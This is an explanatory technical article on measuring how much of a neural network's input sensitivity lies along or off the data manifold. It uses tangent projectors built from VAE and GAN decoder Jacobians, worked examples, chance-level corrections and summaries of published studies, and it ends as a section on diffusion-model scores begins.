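# Using generative models to split a neural network's input sensitivity into on-manifold and off-manifold parts

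## What does it mean to split a network's input sensitivity along and off the data manifold?

A neural network's input sensitivity is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. Real data are assumed to lie near a curved surface called the data manifold. The on-manifold part of the sensitivity is the response to small changes that keep the input realistic, such as the light dimming in a photograph or a dog in it turning its head. The off-manifold part is the response to small changes that make the input unrealistic, such as a faint speckle of unrelated pixel values. A trained network may respond strongly to one kind of change and hardly at all to the other, and a single measure of overall sensitivity doesn't show this difference. Researchers therefore separate the two parts when they study why classifiers fail under small perturbations, or whether heat maps drawn from a classifier's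 gradients are meaningful.

### Gradients and Jacobians

A classifier's input x is a list of D numbers, where D, the ambient dimension, is 1,024 for a 32 × 32 greyscale image and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour image. For a single output f, such as the score for "dog", the input gradient g is the list of the D partial derivatives of f with respect to the input numbers. If the input moves by a small vector u, the output changes by approximately the inner product g · u. The output therefore rises fastest in the direction of g, at a rate equal to the length of g, and to first order it does not change in directions perpendicular to g. A network with several outputs has one gradient for each, and stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian J.

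Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured sensitivity by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If we add independent Gaussian noise u with variance ε to every input coordinate, the output changes by about Ju. The cross terms between coordinates average to zero, so the expected squared change is about ε‖J‖². The norm therefore reflects average sensitivity over all input directions, realistic or not. Across thousands of fully connected image classifiers, a smaller norm correlated with better performance on new data. Novak and colleagues differentiated the class probabilities because the norm for the raw scores (the logits) predicted test performance less well. Other researchers differentiate the logit of the predicted class, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

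The same study contains an early comparison of sensitivity on and off the data manifold, made at different points in input space. Novak and colleagues computed the Jacobian norm along ellipses that passed through three MNIST training images (handwritten digits) and otherwise ran through unrealistic inputs. The function was much more stable near the training images than between them. The split discussed here instead divides the sensitivity at a single input among the directions leading away from it.

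### The manifold, its tangent space and the projector

The manifold hypothesis, as stated in *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), is that real data in a high-dimensional space concentrate near a manifold of much lower dimension. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal argument for it. Drawing pixel values uniformly at random would practically never produce a natural image, so natural images occupy a vanishing part of the space. But a natural image can be deformed slightly and still be a natural image, so the set is smooth in some directions.

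The number of independent directions along the manifold is its dimension k. Pope, Zhu and colleagues estimated k in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. This works because the number of neighbours within a radius on a k-dimensional surface grows as the radius to the power k. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 input values each, their estimates ranged from 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours they counted. For MNIST, the estimates ranged from 7 to 13. To check the method, they generated dog pictures by varying only ten of the generator's inputs, and the estimates settled around ten.

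Using a single manifold dimension k for a whole dataset is a simplification. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes evidence from Brown and colleagues that images of different classes lie on separate manifolds, each with its own dimension. The dimension can also vary from image to image. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a probability model on greyscale ImageNet images with D = 4,096 and measured how many dimensions the probability fills around each image at a given scale. Over a wide range of small scales, they found almost every value from very low to nearly 4,096. Small objects on blank backgrounds had low-dimensional neighbourhoods, and dense textures had nearly full-dimensional ones. Around a dense texture, almost every direction therefore counts as on-manifold,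 which leaves few directions for the off-manifold part. The number of on-manifold directions also depends on the scale chosen.

Where a k-dimensional manifold describes the data, each point on it has a tangent space, the k-dimensional space of directions in which a tiny step stays on the manifold, up to an error that shrinks faster than the step. The remaining D − k perpendicular directions form the normal space. On the Earth's surface, north and east span the tangent space, and straight up is the normal direction. North and east at Quito point differently in space from north and east at Paris, so the tangent and normal directions have to be found separately for each input. For a handwritten digit, a slight slant of the stroke is a tangent direction, while a lone grey pixel in an empty corner is almost entirely a normal one.

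The tangent projector P is the D × D matrix that keeps the tangent part of a vector and deletes the rest. If the columns of a matrix U are k perpendicular unit vectors spanning the tangent space, then P = UUᵀ. The matrix I − P, where I is the identity, keeps the normal part. Applied to a gradient, the two matrices give g = Pg + (I − P)g, and the pieces are perpendicular: their inner product is gᵀP(I − P)g = gᵀ(P − P²)g, and this is zero because projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once. By Pythagoras,

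‖g‖² = ‖Pg‖² + ‖(I − P)g‖².

For any network and any manifold, the squared length of the gradient equals the sum of the squared lengths of its tangent and normal parts. The lengths themselves generally do not add up this way. For example, a gradient of length 5 may have a tangent part of length 3 and a normal part of length 4. For a network with several outputs, the same identity holds for each row of the Jacobian, and therefore for the squared Frobenius norm of the whole Jacobian.

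### Totals, averages per direction, and fractions

There are several ways to report the two parts. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) uses the tangent fraction ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖, which runs from 0 for a purely normal gradient to 1 for a purely tangent one. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantity under the name "alignment score", the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection. The square of this fraction is the tangent part's share of the gradient's squared length. One can also report the two squared lengths themselves, or divide them by k and D − k respectively to get an average per direction.

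These figures can point in opposite directions. Suppose two networks have the following gradients at the same input, with k = 10 and D = 1,024 (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Quantity | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent part, squared length | 5 | 4 |
| Normal part, squared length | 95 | 16 |
| Average per tangent direction | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average per normal direction | 0.094 | 0.016 |
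| Tangent share | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Tangent fraction | 0.22 | 0.45 |

In total, Network A is nineteen times as sensitive off the manifold as on it. Per direction, however, it is about five times as sensitive on the manifold as off it, because the normal (off-manifold) part is spread over 1,014 directions and the tangent (on-manifold) part over only ten. Network B's tangent sensitivity is lower than A's, but its tangent fraction is twice as high because its normal sensitivity is lower by a larger factor. A higher tangent fraction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network relies more on realistic changes.

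The choice between totals and averages per direction also matters in experiments. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) define relative off-manifold robustness as a ratio of totals. The numerator is the expected squared change in output when only the normal part of Gaussian noise is added to an input, and the denominator is the expected squared change when the full noise is added. For small noise of standard deviation σ, these are σ²‖(I − P)g‖² and σ²‖g‖², so the ratio equals one minus the tangent share. This is essentially their theorem that, as the noise vanishes, robustness to off-manifold noise and alignment of the gradient with the manifold are the same property. Their experiments, however, used perturbations of a fixed size, and comparing tangent and normal perturbations of equal length compares averages per direction. Larger perturbations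 add a complication, because a straight step along the tangent space of a curved surface eventually leaves the surface.

A classifier can have a large tangent part and still use the wrong evidence. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish the data manifold from the "signal manifold", which includes only variation relevant to the label. In a photograph of a bird, for example, a change in the foliage behind it can be realistic without helping to identify the species.

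### How much tangent fraction chance alone produces

A vector with no relation to the data still has some tangent part, so a measured tangent fraction is hard to interpret until one subtracts this effect. If a unit vector points in a uniformly random direction, the squares of its D coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same expected value, so each averages 1/D. If the axes are rotated so that the first k span the tangent space, the squared length of the tangent part is the sum of k of these squares, and its expected value is k/D. The tangent fraction is the square root of this squared length, so it is about √(k/D). *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) gives the same intuitive argument.

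For a random direction, the average square root of the tangent share differs slightly from the square root of the average share. A lemma in *Fast Optimal Locally Private Mean Estimation via Random Projections* (2023) bounds the difference by a constant times 1/√(kD), which is small in any practical case. A lemma in *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026) shows that the tangent share follows a Beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (D − k)/2.

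Bordt and colleagues used a version of MNIST that lies on a 10-dimensional manifold in 1,024 dimensions, so a random vector has on average about √(10/1024) ≈ 0.1 of its length in the tangent space. Based on the Beta distribution, this fraction has a standard deviation of roughly 0.02, so a single gradient with a fraction of 0.13 is unremarkable. An average of 0.13 over thousands of inputs would be much harder to attribute to chance.

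The chance level depends on the image size. When Bordt and colleagues enlarged the same digits to 256 × 256 pixels by interpolation, the manifold kept its ten dimensions, but D grew to 65,536 and the chance level fell to 0.012. The tangent fractions of the gradients fell too. Raw fractions are therefore hard to compare across datasets unless each is reported with its own chance level. When k approaches D, even a random vector has a fraction near 1, so the measure is uninformative.

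### Why the directions come from generative models

All of this requires P, which nobody knows for natural data. Knowing k would not be enough, since the measurement needs the tangent directions themselves at each input. Some can be specified by hand. Novak and colleagues, for instance, shifted images sideways to stay close to the data. But this leaves out most tangent directions, such as a change of expression on a face. Differences between an image and its nearest neighbours in the dataset give poor estimates of these directions in high dimensions. Bengio and colleagues explain that the examples are so sparse that the nearest neighbours often have too little in common with the image to show how the manifold curves. A generative model, which is trained to produce new examples that resemble its training data, learns from the whole dataset, so it can give directions even at an input with no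 close neighbours.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns an input into a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, called latent codes, and the decoder turns a code back into a full input. The training loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction and distributions that stray from a fixed one, usually a standard Gaussian, so that codes drawn from the Gaussian should decode to plausible data. As the code varies, the decoder's outputs form a surface in input space, with the latent numbers as coordinates. A standard VAE also adds Gaussian noise around this surface, so its probability distribution fills the whole input space, as Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues stress. The surface used for measurement consists of the noiseless decoder outputs.

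A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no such noise. Its generator maps a random latent code directly to an input. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated inputs from real ones, and the generator learns to produce inputs that the discriminator misclassifies as real. When the code has k numbers and the generator's output changes independently with each, the outputs form a k-dimensional surface. The generator's derivatives with respect to the code give the tangent directions of this surface. A standard GAN has no encoder, so finding the tangent space at a real photograph requires first searching for a code that reproduces the photograph.

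A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from data at many noise levels. Its denoiser gives the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data with respect to the input. When the noise has standard deviation σ, the score equals the denoised input minus the noisy input, divided by σ², so it points from the noisy input towards the model's estimate of the clean one. A diffusion model that works directly on pixels provides a vector field over the whole input space that points back to the data, but it has no low-dimensional code or formula for a surface. Close to a thin surface, the vectors run mostly along the normal directions. Guth and colleagues similarly describe the ideal denoiser as a projection of the noisy point onto the local tangent space.

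### The assumption behind the measurement

A generative model gives the geometry of its learned manifold, the surface that the trained model implies. Reading the result as a statement about real data assumes that this surface is close to the data manifold in both position and orientation. If its tangent space is tilted, the split assigns some of the normal sensitivity to the tangent part, or the reverse. Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the two surfaces are close. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can reproduce every point of the data manifold perfectly and still decode unused codes to points outside it, or reproduce points that do not belong to it.

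Bordt and colleagues avoided the assumption in some of their experiments by sampling new digits from a VAE's decoder, labelling them with an auxiliary classifier, and training the network only on these digits, so that the learned manifold was the data manifold by construction. For CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and for medical scans, they could not get realistic samples from a reasonably short code. They instead trained on an autoencoder's reconstructions of the real images, and the tangent spaces were only estimates. Peng and colleagues relied on more approximations. Their classifiers were trained on private face photographs, but the tangent spaces came from a generator trained on a public collection of other people's faces. The measured alignment therefore depends both on how well the generator fits the public faces and on how closely the two sets of faces lie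 on the same manifold.

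## How does the Jacobian of a VAE or GAN decoder give tangent directions?

A decoder G maps a latent code z of k numbers to a full input G(z) of D numbers. Changing one latent number slightly moves G(z) a short distance along the learned manifold, in a tangent direction. Changing each of the k latent numbers separately gives k such directions, which span the tangent space if none of them is a linear combination of the others.

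The derivatives form the decoder's Jacobian J, which is distinct from the classifier's Jacobian. J has D rows and k columns, and column i contains how fast each output changes as latent coordinate i increases. For a small step δ in the code, G(z + δ) ≈ G(z) + Jδ, so every small movement along the surface is approximately a linear combination of J's columns.

### From an input to its tangent projector

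Splitting a classifier's gradient g at an input x takes four steps:

1. Find a code z for which G(z) reproduces x as closely as possible. A VAE has an encoder for this. For a GAN, one has to search for the code or train an encoder separately.
2. Differentiate the decoder at z, by automatic differentiation or by finite differences, to get J.
3. Find k perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the columns of J. A QR decomposition or a singular value decomposition (SVD) does this, and the vectors form the columns of a D × k matrix U.
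4. Compute the tangent part Pg = U(Uᵀg), and subtract it from g to get the normal part.

The Jacobian also gives the projector directly, since UUᵀ = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ. The k × k matrix JᵀJ holds the inner products of J's columns, and its inverse corrects for columns that differ in length or are not perpendicular.

The decoder's derivatives at z give the tangent directions at G(z), which usually differs slightly from x. Evaluating the classifier at G(z) ensures that the gradient and the tangent space are taken at the same point, but it measures sensitivity at a slightly different input.

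### A worked example

Take a decoder with one latent number (k = 1) and two outputs (D = 2), G(z) = (z, z²). Its outputs trace a parabola. At z = 1 the output is the point (1, 1), and the derivatives of z and z² are 1 and 2, so J = (1, 2), which is the direction of the parabola's tangent line at that point. Suppose the classifier's gradient there is g = (4, 1), which has length √17 ≈ 4.12.

Then Jᵀg = 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 and JᵀJ = 1 + 4 = 5. The tangent part is Pg = (6/5) × (1, 2) = (1.2, 2.4), with length 6/√5 ≈ 2.68. The normal part is (4, 1) − (1.2, 2.4) = (2.8, −1.4), with length 7/√5 ≈ 3.13. The squared lengths, 7.2 and 9.8, add up to 17, the squared length of g. The tangent fraction is 2.68/4.12 ≈ 0.65.

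We can also describe the same parabola with a rescaled code, w = z/10. The decoder becomes G(w) = (10w, 100w²), and the point (1, 1) has the code w = 0.1. The curve and the classifier haven't changed, but J there is now (10, 20).

| Quantity | Code z = 1 | Code w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder Jacobian J | (1, 2) | (10, 20) |
| Latent gradient Jᵀg | 6 | 60 |
| JᵀJ | 5 | 500 |
| Length of JJᵀg | 13.4 | 1,342 |
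| Length of tangent part Pg | 2.68 | 2.68 |

### Latent gradients and projected gradients

By the chain rule, Jᵀg is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the code. This latent gradient takes only one backward pass through the classifier and the decoder, but its size depends on the decoder's scale as well as the classifier's sensitivity. In the example, it rises from 6 to 60 when only the units of the code change. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, describe earlier methods that use the latent gradient to approximate the size of a classifier's gradient along the manifold. Two networks compared through the same decoder share the same units, but comparisons across decoders, or across inputs where one decoder stretches its code by different amounts, also reflect differences in the decoder's scale.

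With several latent numbers, the distortion affects directions too. The SVD of J is UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values s₁, s₂, … and each sᵢ is the speed at which the output moves when the code moves along the i-th column of V. If uᵢ is the i-th column of U, the latent gradient has components sᵢ(uᵢ · g), while the tangent part of g has components uᵢ · g. The latent gradient therefore exaggerates the classifier's response in directions where the decoder's output moves quickly.

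Mapping the latent gradient back into input space makes this worse, because each component of the resulting vector JJᵀg is multiplied by sᵢ twice. In the example, this vector's length is 13.4, more than three times that of the whole gradient, which is impossible for a projection. Peng and colleagues call JJᵀ an unnormalised projector. It describes how an attacker's search through a GAN's latent space moves the image, but they built the true projector from the SVD for their alignment score.

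Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) explain in *Latent Space Oddity* that distances in latent space have no physical units and depend on the details of the network. They instead measure lengths in input space, where a small latent step δ has squared length δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ. The matrix JᵀJ is a Riemannian metric, a rule for measuring lengths that varies from point to point. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, note that a plain gradient step in the code treats the latent space as flat, and they describe earlier work that first multiplies the latent gradient by the inverse of the metric. Mapping the corrected vector (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg into input space gives exactly Pg, whose squared length is (Jᵀg)ᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹(Jᵀg). This equals 7.2 in both codings of the parabola (36/5 and 3,600/500).

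The latent gradient has the right length when J's columns are perpendicular unit vectors. One of the GANs that Yu and colleagues used, the localized GAN, is trained with a penalty that pushes JᵀJ towards the identity matrix. The better the penalty works, the less the correction matters.

### Finding the code

For a VAE, the code for an image is normally the mean of the encoder's distribution. For a GAN, the basic approach, called GAN inversion, is to start from some code and adjust it until the generated image matches the photograph. Gradient-based inversion tends to be slow because a step that suits one latent direction is far too large or too small for another. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce found that the directions that change the image quickly or slowly are similar across a GAN's latent space. They therefore computed these directions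 once, averaged over many codes, and rotated the latent coordinates to line up with them. This brought the generated image closer to the target for three large image generators, BigGAN, PGGAN and StyleGAN2.

Kumar, Sattigeri and Fletcher (2017), in *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs*, trained an encoder E for a GAN to avoid a separate search for each image. When they trained E only on generated images, with the generator fixed, it was not trained on real photographs, and the reconstruction G(E(x)) often showed an object of a different class from x. Such an image gets a tangent space from the wrong part of the manifold. It helped to train the generator and encoder together as a BiGAN, in which the discriminator judges pairs of an image and a code. Many reconstructions still changed class, so Kumar and colleagues also gave the discriminator each real image's code paired with its reconstruction,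 as a further kind of fake. This reduced the class changes, although reconstructions of CIFAR-10 photographs remained poor.

The localized GAN's generator takes both the input x and a short code, and is trained to return x when the code is zero. Its derivatives with respect to the code, evaluated at zero, then span the tangent space at x, so no encoder or search is needed to find a latent code for x.

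*Encoder-Decoder Manifold Alignment for Idempotent Generation* (2026) describes a local check on an encoder. The check uses the k × k Jacobian of the map that decodes a latent code and then encodes the result. If the encoder inverts the decoder, this Jacobian is the identity. A singular value below one means that part of a latent change is lost, because the decoder moves the output in a direction to which the encoder does not fully respond.

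### Computing and storing the derivatives

Reverse-mode automatic differentiation (backpropagation) computes one row of J per pass, so the full Jacobian takes D passes through the decoder. Forward mode computes one column per pass and takes only k. The code that Bordt and colleagues published uses reverse mode and loops over every output pixel, which is practical for a 32 × 32 digit but takes 150,528 passes for a 224 × 224 colour image.

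Finite differences need only ordinary evaluations of the decoder. Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, move the code back and forth along one latent coordinate, decode each position, and take the first principal component of the resulting images, the direction in which they vary most. Repeating this for each coordinate gives k approximate tangent vectors. On the parabola, a one-sided step of 0.1 from z = 1 gives the direction (1, 2.1) and a tangent length of 2.62 instead of 2.68, because the curve bends away from its tangent line. Steps of equal size on both sides give the exact direction, (1, 2), and on a general surface they cancel the leading error. Very small steps increase rounding error. *GeoEdit* (2026) applies principal component analysis in a similar way to samples from a diffusion model, and also shows that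 symmetric steps reduce the deviation from the true tangent space.

Storage is also a constraint, because for CIFAR-10, with D = 3,072, the full matrix P has about 9.4 million entries per image. Yi and colleagues instead stored the two D × k matrices J(JᵀJ)⁻¹ and J. With perpendicular unit columns, the single matrix U is enough. They computed these matrices once, before training a classifier, so training took only 1.24 times as long as ordinary adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs). This meant they could not randomly crop or flip the training images, since a cropped image has a different tangent space from the original.

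Yu and colleagues solve equations of the form (JᵀJ)μ = v without forming J. They use conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of JᵀJ with a vector, and each product takes two backward passes. The same approach can project a classifier gradient g, because solving for μ with v = Jᵀg gives the projection Pg = Jμ. A few iterations give an approximate answer, and the approximation is worst when the decoder stretches some latent directions far more than others.

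### When the columns span a tangent space

The procedure is valid at every code if the decoder is smooth and injective (different codes give different outputs) and J has full column rank, meaning its k columns are linearly independent.

Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns zero for negative inputs and has a kink at zero, so decoders built with it are not smooth. *Deep Autoencoders* (2020) shows that a decoder built from piecewise-linear functions like ReLU divides the latent space into regions and is linear in each. The learned manifold then consists of flat facets, each with a single tangent space, and the tangent space jumps at the edges. J still exists almost everywhere, but the jumps come from the network's architecture and need not correspond to anything in the data. Kumar and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth alternative for this reason. They also removed batch normalisation,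 a layer that rescales values using the other examples in the batch, because it makes the derivatives at one input depend on those examples.

If the decoder is not injective, the learned manifold can cross itself like a figure eight. A point at the crossing has two tangent lines, and the one the Jacobian gives depends on which latent code the encoder or search returns.

The rank condition can fail in several ways. The decoder G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ + z₂, (z₁ + z₂)²) has two latent numbers, but its outputs form the same parabola as before. The two columns of its Jacobian are identical, so JᵀJ has no inverse. A VAE's training penalty often leads the decoder to ignore some latent numbers, and each ignored number gives a column of zeros. The rank also cannot exceed the width of the narrowest layer, as *Deep Autoencoders* notes. The SVD still works in all these cases because it returns zero singular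 values for the missing directions, and the columns of U with nonzero singular values span the directions in which the output moves.

### From contractive autoencoders to GAN tangents

Researchers used tangent directions to train classifiers long before using them to measure sensitivity. *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) traces this work back to handwritten-digit classifiers for which researchers specified the tangent directions by hand, as small rotations, translations and deformations. A penalty then discouraged the classifier's output from changing along these directions, a technique known as tangent propagation.

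In 2011, Rifai and colleagues replaced the hand-made directions with learned ones in the manifold tangent classifier. They took the tangents from a contractive autoencoder, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the encoder's Jacobian to the usual reconstruction loss. Reconstruction requires the encoder to respond to differences between real inputs, and the penalty discourages any other response, so the encoder should react mainly to movement along the manifold. An SVD of its Jacobian at an input gives the leading tangent directions. According to Bengio and colleagues, these looked like small translations or rotations for images and substitutions of words within the same theme for text documents. Training then penalised changes in the classifier's output along these directions.

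The parabola shows why the penalty matters. An encoder that recovers z exactly from (z, z²) must have a gradient (a, b) at the point (1, 1) with a + 2b = 1, because its output must change at the same rate as z along the parabola. Many gradients satisfy this, including (1, 0), the gradient of the encoder that returns the first coordinate. The shortest is (0.2, 0.4), which is parallel to the tangent (1, 2). Penalising the size of the encoder's Jacobian therefore selects the encoder whose gradient lies in the tangent space.

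Kumar and colleagues moved the idea to GANs, which produced sharper samples than autoencoders at the time. They noted that the generator's Jacobian gives the tangent directions, but their experiments used the encoder's Jacobian, which takes less computation by backpropagation because an encoder has few outputs. They justified the substitution with an incorrect lemma, which states that if E(G(z)) = z for all codes z, the rows of the encoder's Jacobian span the tangent space. On the parabola, an encoder that returns the first coordinate satisfies this condition, but its gradient (1, 0) is not tangent. Using that gradient as the tangent direction would give a tangent length of 4 instead of 2.68. The round-trip check also does not detect this error, because the encoder recovers every code exactly.

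The rows of an encoder's Jacobian span the tangent space if the encoder sends each point near the surface to the code of the nearest point on it. *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023) notes that an autoencoder with the lowest possible reconstruction loss would project its data onto the surface in this way. Kumar and colleagues warn that their own encoder may not. In their pictures, the tangent directions from the generator and the encoder both traced the outlines of the objects, but the generator's looked different, and more colourful. This difference fits their warning, but an encoder that only roughly inverts the generator could also cause it. For measurement, the decoder's Jacobian is safer, because its columns are tangent to the learned manifold whatever the encoder does.

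For real data, Kumar and colleagues argued that because a GAN generates realistic samples, its manifold must approximate the data manifold well and its tangents must be close to the true ones. They left the size of the approximation error outside the scope of their work. The argument has two gaps. First, two surfaces can lie very close together and still have very different tangents, for example if one is smooth and the other has fine, steep ripples. Second, a generator can produce convincing images while leaving out some of the ways real images vary, and its tangent space then lacks those directions.

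Kumar and colleagues showed that the estimated directions are useful, which is weaker evidence than checking the angles. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 500 labelled examples, the tangent penalty cut the classifier's error from 18.4% to 5.9%. A penalty on sensitivity in all directions, which needs no manifold, cut it to 10.3%. With 1,000 labels, the penalty on all directions did slightly better (4.7% against 5.3%), although the difference is within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 the gains were small, and they suspected that poor reconstructions had led to poor tangents.

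Yu and colleagues' comparison is also evidence against using image realism to judge tangent quality. Their method trains a classifier to resist the worst small perturbation in the tangent space and, separately, a worst-case perturbation roughly perpendicular to it. They took tangent spaces from a VAE and from a localized GAN. The GAN's images were more detailed, but the VAE gave lower error in every direct comparison, for instance 12.1% against 12.8% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and the larger of two classifiers. They suggest that the VAE's greater diversity exposed more directions along the manifold. The differences are small, and classification error measures tangent quality only indirectly.

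*On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) shows that training a network to give the same output for randomly altered copies of an image approximately penalizes the network's derivatives along the manifold. *Autoencoders for a manifold learning problem with a Jacobian rank constraint* (2023) uses the accuracy of a manifold tangent classifier as one of two scores for the quality of a learned manifold.

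### Uneven spectra and the choice of rank

The projector P gives all k columns of U equal weight, whatever their singular values. This matters because decoders stretch some latent directions much more than others. Wang and Ponce computed a version of JᵀJ at 100 to 1,000 random codes in each of several GANs, from DCGAN to StyleGAN2. They measured distances between images with LPIPS, which compares the responses of a trained vision network instead of raw pixels. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ, which are the squared singular values of the Jacobian, spanned five to ten orders of magnitude, and a few large ones dominated each spectrum.

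In BigGAN, the directions with the largest eigenvalues changed the pose of an animal's head, its size or its distance from the camera. Those with lower eigenvalues changed the background, the shading or fine pixel detail. In a test with 185 people, 93.5% noticed a change when an image moved along the directions with the largest eigenvalues, but only 48.5% did for the smallest, even though Wang and Ponce used steps 5 to 10 times smaller for the largest. In FC6GAN, they could restrict a search of the latent space from 4,096 dimensions to 500 without getting a worse result.

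A full-rank projector counts directions that barely change the image as on-manifold, with the same weight as a turn of the head. If the classifier is sensitive along one of them, that sensitivity goes into the tangent part, although images on the learned manifold hardly vary in that direction. The tiny singular values of these directions also make the projector hard to compute accurately. Single-precision numbers carry about seven significant digits, so when the eigenvalues of JᵀJ span ten orders of magnitude, rounding errors exceed the smallest ones and the inverse in J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ becomes unreliable. An SVD or QR decomposition of J is safer, since the singular values of J span only half as many orders of magnitude.

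The usual remedy is to keep only the r directions with the largest singular values. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical basis for this. For an ideally trained autoencoder, the decoder covers the whole data manifold, and its Jacobian has exactly as many non-zero singular values as the manifold has dimensions. In a real autoencoder, none of the singular values is exactly zero, so r is set to the manifold's dimension. But that dimension is uncertain for natural images, and the singular values may fall off gradually with no clear gap.

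The tangent fraction never falls as r increases, whatever the classifier, because each further direction adds a non-negative term, (uᵢ · g)², to the squared tangent length. The chance level also rises with r. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 input dimensions, it is about 0.06 with 10 directions and 0.22 with 144. A conclusion that holds over a range of r is therefore stronger than one that depends on the cutoff.

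Kumar and colleagues fixed the number of directions at ten. A GAN with ten latent numbers fitted the images badly, so they trained one with a longer latent code, then fitted a small network that compressed the code to ten numbers and expanded it again. As a check, they compared the resulting ten directions with the ten leading directions from an SVD of the encoder's Jacobian. For CIFAR-10, the angles between the two subspaces ranged from 2 degrees for the best-matched pair of directions to 85 degrees for the worst, where 0 means identical and 90 means perpendicular. These angles imply that a vector chosen at random in one subspace would keep, on average, only a little over half its squared length when projected onto the other. The two methods give similar results for the strongest few directions but not for most of the others.

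### Decoder variance in VAEs

The noise a VAE adds to its decoder's output can vary with the code z. In the common Gaussian form, the output is x = μ(z) + s(z) ⊙ ε, where μ(z) is the mean image, s(z) gives each pixel's standard deviation, ε is standard Gaussian noise, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The J in the projector is the Jacobian of μ alone.

Arvanitidis and colleagues showed that the expected metric for the noisy decoder is J_μᵀJ_μ + J_sᵀJ_s, where J_s is the Jacobian of the standard deviation. The second term improves distances between codes if the variance is high where there are no data, because paths through those regions become long and the shortest path between two codes stays near the data. When they clustered the codes of the digits 0, 1 and 2, the F-measure, a clustering score with a maximum of 100%, was 94% with this metric and 78% with ordinary distance in latent space.

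However, including the extra term is a mistake when splitting a gradient. Suppose the parabola's decoder has a standard deviation that grows with z at rate 1 in the first coordinate and stays constant in the second. The metric at z = 1 becomes 5 + 1 = 6, and using 6 in place of JᵀJ gives a tangent part of (1, 2), with length 2.24 instead of 2.68. The matrix J_μ(J_μᵀJ_μ + J_sᵀJ_s)⁻¹J_μᵀ is not a projector, because applying it twice shrinks a vector more than applying it once. The extra term is also unreliable away from the data. Arvanitidis and colleagues found that standard networks give arbitrary variances there, and they proposed a model whose variance grows with distance from the training codes. Many public VAE implementations instead fix the variance at one everywhere, which makes the extra term zero and leaves only the mean decoder's Jacobian.

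### The size of the latent space

The projection is informative about the classifier only if the code is much shorter than the input, but decoders that produce good images tend to need long codes. Bordt and colleagues report that the best VAEs of the time, which stack several layers of latent variables, used codes almost as long as the input. With codes that long, the tangent fraction is near 1 for every classifier.

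For this reason they used simpler autoencoders with shorter codes. Even so, the codes for realistic images were long:

| Dataset | Inputs D | Latent numbers k | Chance level √(k/D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 144 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays | 57,344 | 7,168 | 0.35 |
| Retina photographs | 150,528 | 6,272 | 0.20 |

Bordt and colleagues state a chance level of 0.20 for the X-rays, but their code and image sizes give 0.35 for a single-channel image and 0.20 only for one with three colour channels. A tangent fraction of 0.3 would be well above a chance level of 0.20 but below one of 0.35. The codes also have far more dimensions than the 26 to 43 that Pope and colleagues estimated for ImageNet. If those estimates are even roughly right, most of the 6,272 directions for a retina photograph do not belong to the data manifold.

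Large pretrained image autoencoders offer a compromise. Peng and colleagues took theirs from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that runs diffusion on the codes of a VAE instead of on pixels. The VAE turns a 64 × 64 colour image, with 12,288 numbers, into a code of 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 numbers, so the chance level is about 0.14. The autoencoder includes an encoder, which makes inversion unnecessary, and nobody has to train a new generative model for each dataset. The main drawback is storage. At 32-bit precision, the matrix U takes about 12.6 megabytes for one image, and a training set of 50,000 images would need about 630 gigabytes.

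The Stable Diffusion autoencoder was trained on much more varied images than any one classifier's data. Its codes can also represent many unnatural images, which is why the generator needs a diffusion model to choose plausible codes. If the images of interest form a lower-dimensional surface inside the decoder's surface, their tangent space lies inside the decoder's tangent space. The measured tangent length is then an upper limit on the classifier's sensitivity along the lower-dimensional surface, and some of the sensitivity counted as on-manifold may be to changes that no real photograph would show.

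## How does a diffusion model's score give normal directions?

Finding tangent directions with a decoder requires a latent code for the input. A pixel-space diffusion model doesn't need a code, because one can estimate the normal space from its score and take the orthogonal complement as the tangent space.

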